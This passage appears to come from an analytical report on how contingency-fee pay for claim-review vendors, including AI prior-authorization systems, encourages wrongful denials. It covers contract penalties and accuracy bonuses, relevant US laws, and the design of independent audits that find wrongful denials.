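Khan and colleagues explain this as bargaining. Suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees in tax, and an inspector offers to record nothing. The deal carries risks equivalent to a loss of 2,000 rupees for the owner and 1,000 for the inspector, so together they gain 7,000. If they split the gain evenly, the bribe is 4,500 rupees, which covers the inspector's 1,000 of risk and adds 3,500 as half the gain.

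Now give the inspector a 30 percent bonus on tax collected. The deal costs the inspector another 3,000 rupees, so the joint gain falls to 4,000 and the bribe rises to 6,000. The owner still prefers this to paying the tax, because the bribe and the risk together cost 8,000. But if the risks had been worth 8,000 rupees in total, the bonus would have turned a joint gain of 2,000 into a loss of 1,000, and the owner would have paid the tax. In general, the two sides collude as long as

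r + a + b < 1

where r is the inspector's bonus per rupee of tax, and a and b are the costs of the risk to the owner and the inspector per rupee evaded. A higher bonus ends some corrupt deals and makes the remaining ones more expensive.

Khan and colleagues think performance pay is promising for countries that need more tax revenue, especially for short periods such as a general revaluation of property. They warn that governments may need closer monitoring and direct penalties for bribery, and that other drawbacks might appear only after more than two years.

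The "revenue plus" scheme, which also paid for accuracy, gave up some of the gain in revenue without improving accuracy. One possible reason is that the survey covered only about 25 randomly chosen properties per district, and inspectors would have revalued only about three of those during the trial. Most of a team's accuracy score therefore depended on old valuations. A vendor's accuracy bonus could have the same problem if the buyer calculates it from all decisions, most of them easy approvals, rather than only from denials.

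### How closely the three cases resemble AI review

| | Concentrix | DxID | Punjab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of software | Helped choose which claims to check | Allegedly suggested diagnoses | None |
| Who had the final word | The firm's staff | The firm's coders, or doctors who signed its forms | Tax inspectors |
| Who loses from errors that the fee rewards | Families | Medicare | Property owners |
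| Evidence that pay caused the result | Weak | Weak, since the claims are unproven | Strong |

The Concentrix case is the closest match to a contingency-fee vendor, because an outside firm used data to find claims to refuse and earned a share of the savings. The DxID case is more like AI review, because its software allegedly made predictions that doctors then approved. The Punjab case is the least similar, but it's the only one of the three that shows pay by result changing what officials decided.

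The Punjab result should carry over best to payments with clear rules and a lot of undetected waste. Officials there were undercharging most owners, so pressure to collect more tended to correct mistakes. They could also work out the right tax from a formula. A database search for duplicate bills is similar in both respects. A review of a request for back surgery isn't, and the same pressure on that review could turn correct approvals into wrongful denials.

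Tax inspectors also had a personal reason to be careful. Many taxpayers were more powerful than the inspectors, who worried that an angry one could have them transferred. A patient has no such power over a vendor that may be in another state. In Britain, it took a public outcry to end the contract.

The official records in Punjab did not show the higher bribes, which the researchers found only by asking thousands of property owners. Savings reports and appeal rates could likewise fail to show harm to patients.

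## Which contract terms make a vendor bear the cost of its wrongful denials?

A clawback leaves a vendor only slightly worse off after a reversed denial than if it had approved the request. To make wrongful denials cost the vendor more, a buyer has to add a penalty, base the vendor's pay on something other than denials, or take some choices away from the vendor. The table compares the main options.

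| Term | What it rewards | How it fails | Where buyers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per case | Fast decisions | The vendor gains nothing by finding waste | Some EviCore contracts, HMRC's 2013 pilot |
| Cost reimbursement | Time spent on files | The vendor has no reason to keep costs down or find waste | Medicare's regional contractors |
| Clawback | Denials that survive appeal | Wrongful denials that nobody appeals still pay | Recovery auditors, WISeR, Concentrix |
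| Delayed fee | The same as a clawback | The vendor has to finance the wait | Recovery auditors |
| Penalty per wrongful denial | Denying only when fairly sure | Vendors may refuse it, or approve too much | No clear public example |
| Accuracy bonus | A high accuracy score | It can be too small, or easy cases can dominate the score | Recovery auditors, Punjab |
| Cap on savings pay | Denials, until the vendor reaches the cap | It changes nothing before the cap | No clear public example |
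| Equal pay for correct approvals and denials | Accuracy in both directions | Someone has to re-read both kinds of decision | Partly, for recovery auditors, who also earn fees on underpayments |
| Buyer sets the threshold | Nothing, but it limits the vendor's choices | The vendor can still change the scores | EviCore's clients, according to former employees |

A cap is the easiest of these terms to write into a contract, but it does little for accuracy. Suppose a vendor earns $1,000 per denial, up to $1 million a year, and makes 1,500 denials a year at a steady pace. It reaches the cap at the end of August, and until then it has the same reason to deny claims as it would without a cap. After that, each denial costs it $100 in extra work and earns it nothing, so it does best by approving everything. The cap limits the buyer's bill, but it could make a patient's chance of approval depend on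 the month.

### How large a penalty would have to be

In the earlier example, the request was for $4,000, the fee was 25 percent and a denial added $100 in costs. Denial was in the public interest only if there was more than a 60 percent chance that the request failed the rules, and appeals reversed 8 percent of wrongful denials. Now suppose the buyer also charges a penalty, K, for each wrongful denial that is later reversed.

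To make the vendor's threshold 60 percent as well, the buyer has to set the penalty, K, so that the vendor breaks even by denying a request with a 60 percent chance of failing. The denial brings in a $1,000 fee and costs $100, which leaves $900. It has a 40 percent chance of being wrongful, and an appeal reverses 8 percent of wrongful denials, so the chance of a reversal is 3.2 percent. The vendor breaks even if each reversal costs it $900/0.032, or $28,125. A reversal already takes away the $1,000 fee, so K has to be about $27,100.

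In the symbols used earlier,

K = (fS − c)/((1 − p*)r) − fS

The penalty is large because it has to make up for all the wrongful denials that nobody reverses. A random audit would shrink it. Suppose the buyer audits 10 percent of denials and catches every error in them. Of 100 wrongful denials, appeals alone would miss 92, while appeals and the audit together would miss about 83. That raises r to 0.172 and lowers the penalty to about $12,100.

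| How wrongful denials are caught | Share reversed (r) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 8% | $27,100 |
| Appeals and a 10% audit | 17.2% | $12,100 |
| Appeals and a 25% audit | 31% | $6,300 |
| The rough ceiling for Medicare Advantage appeals | 71% | $2,200 |
| Every wrongful denial reversed | 100% | $1,250 |

The penalty in the last row is too high if a reversal gets the patient the treatment with little harm. If the harm is only $1,000, the right threshold is 20 percent and the penalty falls to $125.

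A buyer that doesn't know r, the share of wrongful denials that appeals catch, can easily set the wrong penalty. If it sets a penalty of $27,100 because it believes appeals catch 8 percent of wrongful denials, and they really catch 71 percent, the vendor will deny only requests that have at least a 95 percent chance of failing the rules, and will let a lot of waste through.

Appeals also reverse some correct denials. If the vendor paid the $27,100 penalty for those too, it would lose money on every denial if appeals reversed more than 3.2 percent of correct ones. The buyer could avoid this by charging the penalty only when an audit finds that the vendor misjudged the file it had at the time. A reversal on appeal would then cost the vendor only its fee. With a 10 percent audit, the penalty for each error found would have to be about $20,800.

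The buyer can also lower the vendor's share of the savings, so that the vendor gains less from each denial. At a 10 percent fee, the penalty needed when only appeals catch wrongful denials is about $9,000 instead of $27,100. At any share, the penalty should rise with the size of the claim, because a fixed sum that deters wrongful denials of $4,000 procedures would be too small for $20,000 operations.

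### Why vendors refuse such terms or charge more for them

A vendor that pays a $27,100 penalty for each denial reversed on appeal would still keep most of its fees, though the penalty looks absurd next to a $1,000 fee to anyone negotiating the contract. If the vendor makes 1,000 denials and 100 of them are wrongful, appeals reverse eight. The penalties and lost fees come to about $225,000, out of $1 million in fees.

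A small vendor faces more risk. With 100 denials, ten of them wrongful, it would average less than one reversal a year. But it has roughly a one in 20 chance of three or more, and three would take about $84,000 of the $90,000 it earns after its extra costs. Such a vendor will ask for a higher fee or decline the contract.

A higher fee requires a higher penalty. The larger vendor would need a 32.5 percent share to earn about $900 per denial again, and the penalty would have to rise to about $36,200. The buyer would pay $1,300 per denial but get back an average of $300 in penalties and returned fees, so its net cost would be about the same as before. The extra expense would come from compensating the vendor for its risk and arguing over each reversal.

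Medicare's attempt to delay its recovery auditors' fees shows how strongly vendors can resist even a milder term. *CGI Federal Inc. v. The United States* (Williams, 2014), a Court of Federal Claims ruling, describes the dispute. Under the auditors' 2008 contracts, Medicare paid them once it had collected an overpayment, typically about 41 days after demanding the money. The auditors had to repay the fee if the provider won an appeal "during the period of performance of this contract". Appeals could take two years or more, so a provider might win after the contract had ended, when Medicare had no clear right to recover the fee.

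CMS considered several solutions, including a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay if the auditor didn't), an escrow account, and withholding part of the fee. In June 2013 it proposed paying the auditors only after the second level of appeal. All four refused, and each said it couldn't agree without a higher fee. CMS dropped the proposal for the time being. The auditors agreed to set money aside for lost appeals and provide guarantees from their parent companies, and CMS raised their fees.

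CMS tried again in January 2014, when it invited bids for new contracts that would make auditors wait between 120 and 420 days after the demand letter for payment. GAO calculated that they would wait longer than 120 days in only about 6 percent of cases, because providers appealed few findings. CGI, one of the four auditors, still declined to bid. One of its vice-presidents testified that the delay would make the work "commercially impracticable". A fraud consultant at Highmark, a large insurer that used four audit firms, testified that he knew of no commercial programme with a wait of 120 days.

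Williams ruled for the government, but an appeals court reversed the decision. According to Justia's summary of the appeal, *CGI Fed. Inc. v. United States* (2015), federal purchasing rules prohibited terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice. Medicare's contracts have nevertheless included the payment delay since 2016. Vendors may have charged more because of the wait, which could be one reason the auditors' average fee seems to have risen.

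The wait itself costs the vendor little. At 10 percent annual interest, waiting 80 more days for a $1,000 fee costs about $22. The cash it ties up may matter more, since a firm with $50 million in annual fees would have another $11 million outstanding at any time. The delay also does little to discourage wrongful denials, because the vendor still collects on every denial that nobody appeals. Its main benefit is that the buyer doesn't have to chase the vendor for repayment. That protection would have helped HMRC, which let Concentrix keep £6.9 million in fees for reversed decisions.

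A large penalty would be similarly hard to collect, because a vendor can't pay more than it owns. The contract would probably need to require a bond or hold back part of the vendor's earlier fees. A large penalty would also give the vendor a strong reason to avoid formal reversals. The vendor could deny valid requests, then approve those of patients who complain before anyone rules on their appeals. Those patients would get their treatment sooner, but the vendor would keep its fees for the other denials. To prevent this, the contract has to count denials the vendor reverses informally as well as those overturned on appeal.

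### Paying for correct approvals as well

A buyer could instead pay the vendor's costs plus a bonus for each decision, approval or denial, that a later check finds correct. If the bonus is the same for both, the vendor earns the most by denying a claim only when denial is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

In the example, a wrongful denial does $6,000 of harm and a wrongful approval wastes $4,000, so the threshold for denying a request should be a 60 percent chance that it fails the rules. The bonuses for correct approvals and correct denials should have the same ratio as these harms, and should be equal only when the two mistakes are equally harmful. If a correct approval earns $60 and a correct denial earns $40, the vendor gains from denying only when the chance is above 60 percent.

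A bonus for correct decisions works without the huge sums that a penalty requires. The buyer can check a random 10 percent of approvals and 10 percent of denials, then pay $600 for each correct approval and $400 for each correct denial, which still averages $60 and $40 per correct decision. Wrongful denials that nobody appeals are less of a problem, because the bonus doesn't depend on an appeal.

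The buyer has to estimate the vendor's costs well. In the example, a denial costs the vendor $100 more in work than an approval, and if the buyer covers only $90 of that, the vendor's threshold rises to 70 percent. The bonuses also give the vendor little reason to read files when waste is rare. If one request in ten fails the rules, a vendor that approves every request unread is right 90 percent of the time and earns an average of $54 per request. If it reads every file and never makes a mistake, it earns $58. The extra $4 wouldn't pay for a nurse's time, so the contract would have to require the reading and pay for it separately.

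### When only part of the job is easy to measure

If checking decisions is too difficult, a buyer might do better to stop paying for savings. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show when a fixed wage works better than a bonus. For example, home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though builders often finish late and the delay can be very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because a homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder paid for speed would neglect both.

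In their model, a worker divides attention between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The worker's pay is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is the fixed wage. They make two assumptions that matter here:

- The job is worthless if the worker gives no attention to the unmeasured task.
- The worker will put in some effort without a bonus, and doesn't mind how to divide it.

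With no bonus, the worker is willing to divide their effort as the employer asks. Any bonus makes an hour on the measured task pay better than an hour on the unmeasured one, so the worker spends no time on the unmeasured task and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus rate is therefore zero, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

Suppose a doctor who reviews claims is willing to work eight hours a day. She can look for evidence against requests, which produces measurable savings, or for evidence in their favour, which mostly prevents mistakes that nobody would notice. If the value of her work is the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each, four hours on each gives a value of four. A bonus for savings leads her to spend all her time on evidence against requests, so the value falls to zero, even if the bonus also persuades her to work ten hours instead of eight.

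Real reviews don't fit the assumptions exactly. A one-sided search is still useful because it catches duplicate bills and useless scans. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that a bonus for one task should be smaller when competing tasks are harder to measure. This supports a lower share of savings, but not necessarily zero.

The assumption about willing workers fits a salaried doctor, who may read both sides of a file out of professional duty, better than it fits a company. A vendor on a flat fee per case decides how many doctors to hire and how many minutes each gets, and it makes more money when they read less. The model therefore supports paying reviewers a salary and reimbursing the vendor's costs more than it supports a flat fee per case. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention related work by Laffont and Tirole, who found that concern for quality helps explain why buyers agree to cover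 a supplier's costs.

In their model, the bonus does harm by diverting attention. But a vendor paid a share of savings can lower its threshold for denial in a minute without neglecting anything, so this kind of pay can produce wrongful denials even if reviewers have plenty of time. Flat pay also removes the incentive to lower the threshold, so the case for it here is in some ways stronger than the model suggests.

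The case against paying for savings weakens once the buyer checks accuracy. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay workers by the piece often monitor quality carefully too. A buyer can safely pay for savings if it regularly re-reads denials, but not if it looks only at a monthly savings report.

They also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the remaining tasks to another with weak incentives. A health plan could pay one firm a percentage of the savings from finding duplicate bills, and reimburse another for the cost of judging whether patients need back surgery. The firm paid a percentage should not also decide medical necessity, because it would then have a reason to focus on whichever denials pay most.

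### Would flat pay let waste through?

The most serious objection to flat pay is that a vendor may stop looking for waste if it earns nothing from a denial. The tax experiment in Punjab supports this, since inspectors collected more when they earned a share of the revenue, but not clearly more when they only got closer attention.

Other evidence suggests that flat pay doesn't have to make reviewers lenient. Medicare's cost-reimbursed regional contractors and the firm in HMRC's fixed-fee pilot both challenged a large share of the cases they reviewed, though that doesn't show that the challenges were correct.

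Even if a flat-fee vendor misses more waste, it may still be the better choice, depending on how much harm a wrongful denial causes. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 requests for $4,000 each fail the rules. A vendor paid from savings catches 90 of them but wrongly denies 50 valid requests, while a flat-fee vendor catches 60 and wrongly denies ten. The table uses these invented numbers and leaves out the vendors' fees.

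| | Paid from savings | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Waste prevented | $360,000 | $240,000 |
| Harm before treatment, at $6,000 per wrongful denial | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Net benefit before treatment | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Harm after payment, at $1,000 per wrongful denial | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Net benefit after payment | $310,000 | $230,000 |

The flat fee does better for prior authorization, where patients can lose treatment, and worse for audits of bills already paid. With these numbers, the two payment arrangements do equally well when a wrongful denial does $3,000 of harm. A buyer could reasonably use one for prior authorization and the other for audits, even with the same two vendors.

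### Taking the threshold away from the vendor

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that a buyer can restrict what a worker does instead of paying for a better result, and that this is especially useful when performance is hard to measure. In claim review, the buyer could set the score at which the software stops approving requests automatically, and the contract could bar the vendor from changing it without written permission.

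The buyer would also need a record of every change, with the date, the old and new settings, the reason and the person who approved it. It could then compare denials for each service before and after each change. No such evidence is public for EviCore's adjustable cut-off.

A software update can send more requests to a reviewer even if the threshold stays the same. If the threshold is 60 and a new version adds ten points to every request's risk score, requests that used to score 50 now go to a reviewer, just as if someone had lowered the threshold to 50. The record must therefore also include new versions of the model and changes to its prompts and to the paperwork rules. The buyer should also run each new version on the same set of old files before allowing its use.

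This term works only if the buyer wants accurate decisions. If the buyer wants more denials, someone else, such as a state regulator, has to check the record.

Some new laws could help with this. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, requires AI systems used in utilization review to keep audit logs and "model-governance records". It doesn't mention thresholds, so regulators may have to decide whether those records must include threshold changes. Maryland requires AI tools for utilization review to be open to state inspection and audit, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

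### What the law says about reviewers' pay

Some American laws already restrict pay that encourages denials, and most predate the current debate about AI. The broadest federal rule covers Medicaid managed care. Under section 438.210(e) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), each contract must provide that pay for "individuals or entities" conducting utilization review doesn't give them incentives to deny, limit or discontinue medically necessary services. The word "entities" means the rule covers outside firms as well as their doctors.

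In the earlier example, the vendor profited from denying a request that was certainly valid, even with a clawback. This weakens the argument that a contingency fee complies with the rule because the vendor is supposed to earn it only for refusing unnecessary care. A fee with a large enough penalty might comply, because the vendor would then lose money by denying valid requests.

Oklahoma Complete Health's *Incentives Statement* similarly says that the plan doesn't reward reviewers, including those at outside firms, for issuing denials. But the plan itself still has a financial incentive to deny care, because states pay Medicaid plans a set amount per member. The Center for Health Care Strategies' *Striking a Balance in Utilization Management* warns that tighter state budgets may reinforce that incentive.

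The US Labor Department's narrower rules for employer health plans forbid a plan from basing an individual's hiring, pay or promotion on how likely that person is to support denying benefits. This protects a doctor whose manager wants more denials, but it doesn't clearly stop the doctor's employer from earning a share of the savings while paying the doctor a fixed salary.

New York's ban on such pay is more detailed. The New York State Senate's *Required and prohibited practices* (2022), which gives the text of the state's insurance law, prohibits a utilization review agent from paying its employees, agents or contractors a percentage of the amount by which a claim is reduced. The review agent also can't base their pay on the number or cost of their denials, or use "any other method that encourages the rendering of an adverse determination". That phrase could cover risk contracts. The law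 clearly prevents a vendor from paying its doctors per denial, but it applies to the vendor's own fee only if the insurer paying that fee also counts as a review agent.

New York has a matching ban for the outside reviewers who hear appeals, according to FindLaw's *Prohibited practices*. HMRC had no such safeguard when Concentrix, which was paid from savings, reconsidered its own decisions.

California regulates the vendor more directly. Its *Health and Safety Code section 1399.56* (Public.Law) prohibits basing the pay of anyone a health plan retains to review claims on a percentage of the reduction in a claim, or on the number or cost of the claims they deny. The rule may not cover a risk contract, because the vendor's profit depends on total spending rather than on the number of denials.

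Federal rules on doctors' pay also treat those two arrangements differently. For certain health plans, federal regulations (eCFR) prohibit any specific payment to a doctor for limiting necessary care to an individual patient. A doctor's pay can still depend on the cost of care, but only under conditions such as stop-loss protection, which limits the doctor's losses on very expensive patients. A similar rule could make sense for vendors, since a vendor with a contingency fee profits from each denial separately, whereas a doctor with a thousand patients gains little from refusing care to one of them.

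Penalties for breaking review laws vary widely. Compliance Today (2026), a magazine for compliance staff, describes one state law with fines of up to $50,000 per violation by a review agent. That is more than the $27,100 penalty in the example, but regulators impose it for breaking the rules on review, not for a wrong decision in itself. Fines may also be far below the maximum. Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000, or about $200 per violation.

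### What the new AI laws leave out

The state AI laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly regulate who makes a denial and what the insurer discloses, not how anyone is paid. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists new laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington, and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) adds Indiana and Maryland. Neither describes a provision on vendors' pay. These summaries could omit such a clause, but the text of Colorado's act and the insurance parts of Iowa's *House File 2635* (Iowa General Assembly, 2026) contain none.

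The laws still affect a vendor's incentives indirectly. Iowa will require that any refusal of a doctor's request be decided by another doctor in the same or a similar specialty, who must sign a written explanation. The vendor must also attest to that doctor's qualifications. These requirements raise the cost of a denial. But if the cost rises from $100 to $300 in the example, a wrongful denial still earns the vendor $620 on average, so the requirements alone won't change its threshold. Iowa also lets the insurance commissioner suspend a firm's authority to conduct reviews for a pattern of violations, which could worry a vendor much more.

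Reporting rules could make bad incentives easier to notice. According to Silverboard and colleagues, Maryland requires insurers to report their denials every quarter and whether they used AI, and the commissioner can investigate a significant increase. Washington requires a count of prior authorization requests denied with the help of AI. Regulators would learn little from either figure about the effect of pay unless insurers also had to report which reviewers earn a share of the savings, which would be a small addition to the form.

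Several other bills take the same approach, and one in Louisiana goes further than most. It would presume a denial invalid if AI contributed materially to it, unless the insurer could prove that a person reached the decision independently. *Louisiana bill would require human review of AI-driven coverage denials* (Becker's) reported that lawmakers were advancing the bill, but Louisiana isn't on the list of seven states with new laws. The presumption should help patients win more appeals, but it would also reverse some correct denials that the insurer had documented badly, and it wouldn't help patients who never appeal.

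A New Hampshire bill would require records of AI use and a qualified health care provider for each denial, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*. New York's bill, introduced in May according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S10241* (2026), covers AI in utilization review and the notices patients receive. In Congress, Representative Mike Kelly's bill aims to reduce delays in Medicare Advantage. Roll Call's *Prior authorization bill now eligible for House fast track* (2026) reported in June that the bill could soon reach the House floor. The attempts to end WISeR would affect pay per denial more directly, but by stopping the programme rather than changing the fee.

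### Why traditional Medicare can pay this way

Each restriction on reviewers' pay applies only to certain kinds of insurance. The Medicaid rule covers contracts with managed care plans, and the Labor Department's rules cover employers' plans. State insurance laws don't apply to a federal programme, and they often don't cover the plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Illinois's new law, for example, excludes those plans.

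None of these rules apply to traditional Medicare, whose two savings-based programmes have separate legal bases. Congress required Medicare to pay recovery auditors from the money they recover. CMS runs WISeR under a law that lets it test new ways of paying for care and waive many of Medicare's usual requirements during the test.

CMS oversees both WISeR and the Medicaid rule, which makes the difference between them odd. A technology company in WISeR can earn $950 for refusing a $4,000 treatment, but a Medicaid managed care contract that offered the company the same fee for the same review would probably break the rule. CMS can cite WISeR's clawback, free resubmissions and quality scores as protections for patients, but a Medicaid plan with the same protections would still have to show that its fee created no incentive to deny necessary care.

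CMS could apply that test to WISeR by changing the vendors' agreements.

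## What kind of audit finds wrongful denials?

Penalties for wrongful denials and bonuses for accuracy work only if someone finds the wrongful denials. Buyers and regulators often judge accuracy by counting appeals, which costs little. Re-reading a random sample of decisions costs more, but it also catches mistakes nobody appealed.

### What appeals miss

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS, by KFF's count. Suppose two insurers each make 1,000 wrongful denials, patients appeal them at those rates, and every appeal succeeds. One reverses 16 denials and the other 199, although they made the same number of mistakes.

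AcademyHealth also warns against applying the overturn rate from appeals to unappealed denials, which tend to be weaker cases. If a doctor never sends a request, there is no denial to appeal.

The best evidence on how much appeals miss comes from HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the federal audit behind the 13 percent figure. Its reviewers re-read 247 prior authorization denials from June 2019. The insurers had reversed only about one in five of the denials where the request met the coverage rules within three months, or an estimated 2.8 percent of all denials.

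That makes r, the chance that a wrongful denial is reversed, about 0.21 in the earlier model, far below the rough ceiling of 0.71. The sample was small, so the true value of r could be half or double this estimate, and some reversals may have come after three months.

The audit also allows a rough estimate of how often appeals reverse correct denials. HHS OIG found that 2.8 percent of prior authorization denials were both wrongful and reversed. In 2018, insurers reversed 5.7 percent of their prior authorization denials on appeal. If the rate was similar in the year the audit covered, about half of the reversals were of denials that HHS OIG's reviewers would have upheld. The margin of error is wide enough that the real share could be much smaller.

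### How the federal audit worked

HHS OIG listed every denial that 15 large insurers issued in one week and drew a random sample. Coding experts checked each case against the rules. If the case depended on medical need, a doctor read the patient's records. When that doctor thought the patient needed the treatment, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the denial counted as wrongful.

Reading the files also showed why insurers made mistakes. One refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old at risk of falling because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that Medicare does not have. Another refused a bladder treatment on the grounds that records were missing, when it already had them.

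CMS audits Medicare Advantage insurers every year and reads some of their denials, but HHS OIG noted that CMS didn't calculate an error rate. Without one, the audits can't show whether insurers are improving.

The audit's design probably made the 13 percent estimate a little low, because a single doctor could uphold a denial but a finding against the insurer needed the panel's agreement. The reviewers also knew that the insurer had refused every request in the sample, which could have influenced them in either direction.

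### Auditors who didn't work for the firms they audited

An auditor can also have a financial reason to miss errors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), less than it cost to take and analyse the required samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

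The experiment covered 473 factories in two regions and lasted two years. A lottery placed about half of them under new rules:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A lottery |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |
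| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on the rechecks |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements at the same factories showed that 59 percent did. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

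Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than in the comparison group. Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, which face the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

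The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but it began in all the reformed audits at once. The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade over time if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

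The auditors in Gujarat favoured the firms that paid them. An auditor hired by a claims vendor would have a similar reason to find the vendor's denials correct. An auditor hired by an insurer that profits from denials might too, so having the buyer choose the auditor isn't always enough. A regulator could instead collect a fee from all vendors, pay the auditors from it and assign them by lottery.

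*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes similar proposals for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI models. It recommends disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between audit firms and AI companies. It also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

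Vendors can also usefully test themselves. Anterior, which sells AI for prior authorization, evaluated its own system's fairness in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026). But a buyer shouldn't use such a self-test to set the vendor's pay, because the vendor decides what to test and what to publish.

### How many files to read

The auditor should draw random files from a complete list of the vendor's decisions, including approvals. Approvals show how much waste the vendor lets through, and including them means the people re-reading the files can't assume that every request was denied. The list should also include withdrawn requests and partial approvals. According to KFF, 27 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

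The precision of the result depends on the number of files. If a share p of n denials turns out to be wrongful, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an error rate of 10 percent, that gives:

| Denials re-read | Margin of error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 points | 2% to 18% |
| 100 | 6 points | 4% to 16% |
| 400 | 3 points | 7% to 13% |
| 1,600 | 1.5 points | 8.5% to 11.5% |

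Halving the margin of error requires four times as many files. The vendor's size hardly matters, because a sample of 400 files gives almost as precise an estimate for a million denials as for 10,000.

An audit of 50 files could expose a disastrous vendor, but the sample is too small to set anyone's bonus. If the auditor spreads 400 files evenly across WISeR's 13 services, each service gets about 31, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the auditor reads 400 denials each year, the overall error rate has to change by about four points from one year to the next before the change is clearly more than chance.

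Such an audit costs little compared with the vendor's fees. If two doctors review 400 denials, each spending half an hour per denial at $150 an hour, their review costs $60,000. A vendor paid $950 per denial earns $9.5 million from 10,000 denials.

A sample of decisions can't include requests that doctors never sent. To look for those, a buyer could compare treatment rates for similar patients in places with and without review, as Shi did for hospital admissions. The buyer could also ask the vendor how many requests doctors' offices began in the vendor's portal but never submitted, then phone a random sample of those offices to ask why.

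### Re-reading without knowing the decision

Before the doctors see a file, the auditor should remove the vendor's decision, the software's score and any letter to the patient. A doctor who has just read a confidently worded reason for denial may look for evidence that supports it.

The doctors should check twice whether each request met the rules, first on the evidence the vendor had at the time and then on the complete medical record. The first check measures the vendor's judgment, and the second measures what the patient lost. If the surgeon's office forgot to attach a scan, the denial could be correct on the evidence the vendor had and still deprive the patient of covered care.

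Two doctors should read each file separately, because they will sometimes disagree. Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose each doctor finds 10 percent of denials wrongful. If they picked those denials at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time, mostly by both upholding the denial. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

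If the doctors agree on 90 percent of files, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The reviewing doctors' mistakes can also distort the error rate. Suppose 10 percent of denials are wrongful, but the doctors miss a fifth of those and wrongly object to 5 percent of the correct denials. They will report an error rate of 12.5 percent, and more than a third of the denials they object to will have been correct. A third doctor should therefore settle disagreements in both directions.

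Good doctors will disagree about some files no matter how many of them review each one. The auditor should report those files separately instead of forcing a verdict, because they can reveal where the vendor has set its threshold for approval. If doctors split on 60 of 1,000 randomly chosen requests and the vendor denied 55 of those 60, no single denial is clearly wrong, but the vendor is deciding nearly every doubtful case against the patient.

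The auditor should also weight each error by the harm it does. The price of the denied item is a poor guide to harm, since going without a $112 walker could lead to a broken hip. Suppose two vendors each have 40 wrongful denials in a sample of 400. The first vendor's errors all cause short delays that do $500 of harm each, for a total of $20,000. The second has 36 such delays and four denials that do $50,000 of harm each, for a total of $218,000. Their error rates are identical, but the second vendor has done about 11 times as much harm.

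A random sample can easily miss rare but serious errors. An auditor can read extra files for services where a wrongful denial would do the most harm, then adjust the totals so that those services don't count for more than their share.

### Checks that only software allows

Software can judge the same request repeatedly as if for the first time, which a nurse can't do, and this makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose an auditor keeps 2,000 old requests that doctors have already judged and runs them through each new version of the software. The new version sends 50 requests to review that the old one approved, and approves ten that the old one sent to review. The auditor needs to study only those 60 files to find out whether the change made the system more accurate or just stricter. Comparing two ordinary samples of 400 requests would probably miss a change this small.

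The vendor shouldn't have the test files in advance, since it could tune its software to them. The auditor should also replace some of the files regularly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that a major change to the system trigger a new review. For a claims vendor, an accuracy bonus could stop when the software changes and resume only after the new version passes.

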